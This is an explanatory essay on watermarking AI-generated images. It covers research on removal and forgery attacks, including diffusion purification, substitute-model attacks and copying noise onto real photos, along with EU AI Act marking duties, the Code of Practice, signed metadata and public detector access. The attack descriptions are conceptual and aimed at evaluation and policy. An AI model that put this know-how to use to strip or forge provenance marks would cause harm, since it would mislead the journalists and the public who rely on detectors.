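 *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* adds that watermarks still persist through standard editing.

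Removing a watermark may leave detectable traces even when the picture looks convincing. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, trained detectors to recognize the output of six removal methods. With thresholds set to flag about 1 percent of clean images, each detector caught at least 99 percent of the images processed by its removal method. Of 750 images from five of the methods, only one had lost the watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the trace detector.

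They tested Zhao and colleagues' method, which removed a newer watermark called PRC from only 2 of 186 images. PRC hides its signal in the starting noise, where it looks random to anyone without the key. Cao and colleagues had found that the same attack left only 69 percent of PRC's bits readable. Both results can be true, because a detector may still recognize a watermark when it can no longer read the whole message.

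Goonatilake and Ateniese trained each trace detector on examples from a known removal method, so the results do not show that it would catch an unfamiliar one. JPEG compression also weakened the traces, and for one removal method the detector caught only 70 percent of the compressed images at the same 1 percent setting. Harmless AI editing may also leave a trace. Light edits rarely set off the detectors, but Goonatilake and Ateniese did not test harmless edits as heavy as the attacks. They also did not test substitute-model attacks.

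They also proved that, under idealized assumptions, removing a watermark need not leave traces. A removal method could keep a picture's content and replace the remaining detail so that its output matched clean images exactly, leaving nothing for any detector to find.

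## What the results mean for rules on marking AI images

Saberi and colleagues conclude that a better watermark would have to change the image substantially, be hard for an ordinary classifier to learn, and resist noise copied from other watermarked images. They call designing one "challenging, but not necessarily impossible." They do not recommend any policy. The policy conclusions came later, from interviews and from other people.

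### The dispute in 2023

Soheil Feizi, one of the paper's authors, was far more pessimistic in a Wired interview, which TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* reproduces. "We broke all of them," he said, and he saw "no hope" for low-budget watermarks. He doubted that watermarking was a good use of resources for companies like Google. He told Tech Brew that low-budget watermarks would never become reliable and that an unreliable watermark gives "zero information."

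"All of them" is fair if it means the seven watermarks in the experiments, since at least one attack seriously weakened each. The theorem doesn't support "never", because at the distances the paper reports, it doesn't rule out a very good detector after moderate purification.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Wired that nobody expects watermarking to be enough on its own, but that robust watermarks are part of the solution. Tom Goldstein and Yuxin Wen, who helped design Tree-Ring, took a similar view. Goldstein accepted that sophisticated attackers will always get through. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he said.

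Both sides agree that a skilled attacker can remove a watermark. They disagree about how much that matters, which depends on how many harmful fakes come from people who would bother to remove one. The paper has no data on this. Goldstein's defence also works better for removal than for forgery, because a detector that misses some fakes can still be trusted when it finds a watermark, unless people can put that watermark on real photographs.

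### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). For large companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

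The Act sets no numerical standard for robustness. The marking must work reliably, withstand changes to the image and be compatible with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible." What counts as feasible depends partly on cost and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art." A company whose watermark failed would have a weak defence if it cited Saberi and colleagues' theorem as proof that robustness is not feasible, because the theorem puts no limit on how badly the attacker damages the picture. Some newer watermarks also survive purification that defeated older ones, so the state of the art has advanced.

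Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July 2026, people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity and post them on social media have no duty under the Act to label them. The provider of the generator must still mark the images, so the hidden mark may be the only one that the Act guarantees. The marking duty also covers open-source systems but not stand-alone models, although the Commission encourages developers of those models to build in marking. An attacker who purifies a picture with a downloaded diffusion model may therefore be using a model whose developer never had to add a watermark.

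The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June, gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive proof of compliance. However, the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board consider the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and that companies that do not sign may face closer scrutiny.

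### How the Code deals with attacks

Under the Code, companies must make sure their marking survives ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They must also assess how well it resists deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification. These four categories cover all three attacks in the paper. Diffusion purification is a form of regeneration, the substitute-model attack is a form of removal, and the blended-noise forgery copies a watermark from one image to another.

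However, the Code has no pass mark for any of these attacks. Each company decides which attacks are plausible threats to its product and tests against its own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Bringing in outside experts is optional.

Whether a watermark passes a test can depend on which attack the test uses. Tree-Ring survived purification almost intact but failed against an attack that used a substitute model, so a company that tested it only against purification would report that it was excellent.

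Under the Code, companies are to measure resistance to attack by whether their detector can detect tampering with a mark to misrepresent an image's origin. That suits forgery, but a successful removal leaves no mark to examine. Companies must also report a general measure of accuracy, such as an error rate, but the Code does not explicitly require the evasion error and the spoofing error at the same threshold. A regulator would need both figures, at the threshold that the public detector uses, to see how the company had traded one off against the other.

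The Code also requires the watermark to be imperceptible, so a logo in the corner isn't enough. Watermarks with a high perturbation budget can still qualify, since Tree-Ring is invisible. But Tree-Ring has to be added while the image is being generated. The Code also lets companies add a watermark afterwards, and hiding one at that stage usually means keeping the changes faint.

Classifier-based detection, which the Code calls forensic detection, is optional, and companies that use it may show the results only to verified experts. The drafters considered it too immature to meet the Act's requirements, which fits the evidence that classifiers fail on deliberately altered images.

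### When a detector finds no mark

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 images, 100,000 of them AI-made. Its detector catches 95 percent of marked images and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unmarked ones. The table compares the results when every AI image carries a readable mark with the results when a fifth do not, because someone removed the mark or the generator never added one.

| | Every AI image marked | A fifth without a readable mark |
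|---|---|---|
| AI images flagged | 95,000 | 76,020 |
| AI images not flagged | 5,000 | 23,980 |
| Real images flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Real images not flagged | 899,100 | 899,100 |
| AI-made share of unflagged images | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Before the check, a random image has a 10 percent chance of being AI-made. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.6 percent in one case and 2.6 percent in the other. This is useful, contrary to Feizi's remark, but it does not show that any particular image is real. A better detector would barely lower the 2.6 percent figure, because most of the AI images missed in that case have no mark. Even if the detector caught every marked image, 2.2 percent of the unflagged images would still be AI-made.

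The images that people most want to check are not a random sample, though. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspicious pictures. Half are AI-made, and four-fifths of those have no readable mark because their makers were trying to deceive. If the same detector finds no mark in one of these pictures, the chance that it is AI-made falls only from 50 to 45 percent. Feizi is nearly right in this case, because a missing mark is much weaker evidence that a picture is real when the people making fakes have a reason to remove it.

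OpenAI's public checking tool reflects this problem. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that if the tool finds no mark, it does not give a definitive answer about whether the image came from OpenAI.

### When a detector finds a mark

If every AI image on the imaginary platform is marked, 900 of the 95,900 flagged images are real, or just under 1 percent. If forgers then put the watermark on 10,000 real photographs and the detector flags them all, about 10 percent of flagged images are real. A company that measured only the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs would miss this increase, because that rate would still be 0.1 percent.

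One of the Code's rules could make forgery harder to fix. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognize content that the company marked earlier. Otherwise, millions of AI images might become undetectable. But if attackers have learned to forge the old watermark, the new detector may accept their forgeries too.

A genuine watermark can also mislead, because SynthID marks images that AI has edited as well as those it has created. A real photograph with a retouched background could carry the same watermark as an invented scene. Article 50(2) exempts standard editing assistance and changes that do not substantially alter the original, but it does not forbid companies from marking such images. The Code allows but does not require detectors to show how much of a picture AI changed, or where.

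A watermark also does not prove who made an image. At best it identifies the company whose system produced or edited the image, and even that is unreliable if someone can forge the watermark.

### Signed metadata and stored fingerprints

The Code's drafters accepted that, for most content, no single kind of mark can currently meet all the Act's requirements. For images that people can share online, companies must normally use both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. They may also store fingerprints, but fingerprints alone are not enough.

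Signed metadata is a record of where an image came from, attached to the image file. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator writes the record, then uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record and the image. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the record or the image, or copied the record to another image.

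Metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting an image, or changing its file format, can strip or break the metadata. OpenAI therefore puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in its images. The metadata can carry more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

| Method | What can defeat it | What can make it misleading |
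|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Purification or a substitute-model attack | A watermark copied onto a real photograph |
| Signed metadata | A screenshot or a website that strips metadata | A stolen signing key |
| Stored fingerprint | A large change to the image, or deletion of the company's record | A chance match in a large database |

Using several marking methods makes accidental loss less likely because they fail in different ways. A social network might remove the metadata when someone uploads a picture, but the watermark can still identify it as AI-generated. Combining methods helps less against a deliberate attacker. Purification produces a new picture, and the attacker can leave out the old metadata, so the new picture may carry neither of the required marks.

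The company keeps the stored fingerprint, so an attacker cannot delete it. A purified picture may still match the fingerprint if it closely resembles the original. However, the Code requires companies to limit how long they keep these records, so the company may already have deleted the fingerprint.

The rules for signatures also have a gap. Companies must normally keep their signing keys secret, but the Code makes an exception where this is not possible, for example when a generator runs on the user's own computer. A user who extracted the key could sign false records. A valid signature from such a generator is therefore weaker evidence than one from a company's own servers.

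### Who should be able to use a detector

Until recently, Google limited its checking site, SynthID Detector, to selected testers. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone platform for checking content online. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use the detector to check images, video and audio from Google and its partners, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

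The new site was less of a change for attackers than it might seem. Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that people could already check for SynthID through Google's Gemini chatbot or OpenAI's website. The site mainly saves the public from guessing which company's tool to try.

The Code requires this kind of openness. If the general public may see a company's AI images, the company must give the public access to a detector. Access is normally free, although smaller companies may charge heavy users. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers get unlimited free access.

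But an open detector also helps attackers who work by trial and error. They can alter a picture, check whether the detector still finds the watermark, and try again. The Code encourages companies to limit how often each user can query the detector, which slows such attacks. That limit works for an online service, but the Code also allows companies to release their detector as downloadable software, which an attacker could run as often as they liked. Detailed results may make the search easier still. When Google launched its portal in 2025, it explained in *SynthID Detector* that the portal would highlight the parts of an image most likely to contain the watermark. This helps a journalist looking for an edited area, but it could also show an attacker where to concentrate.

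Keeping the detector private would not have stopped any of the three attacks by Saberi and colleagues, since none of them needs access to it. A private detector would make trial and error harder, but the public could not use it to check images.

Companies that sign the Code must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One option is a signpost, a publicly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use. This would save a newsroom from running every detector on every picture. But since anyone can read the signpost, an attacker can easily check whether they have removed it. A service that relied on signposts alone might then never run the right detector, even if the watermark had survived.
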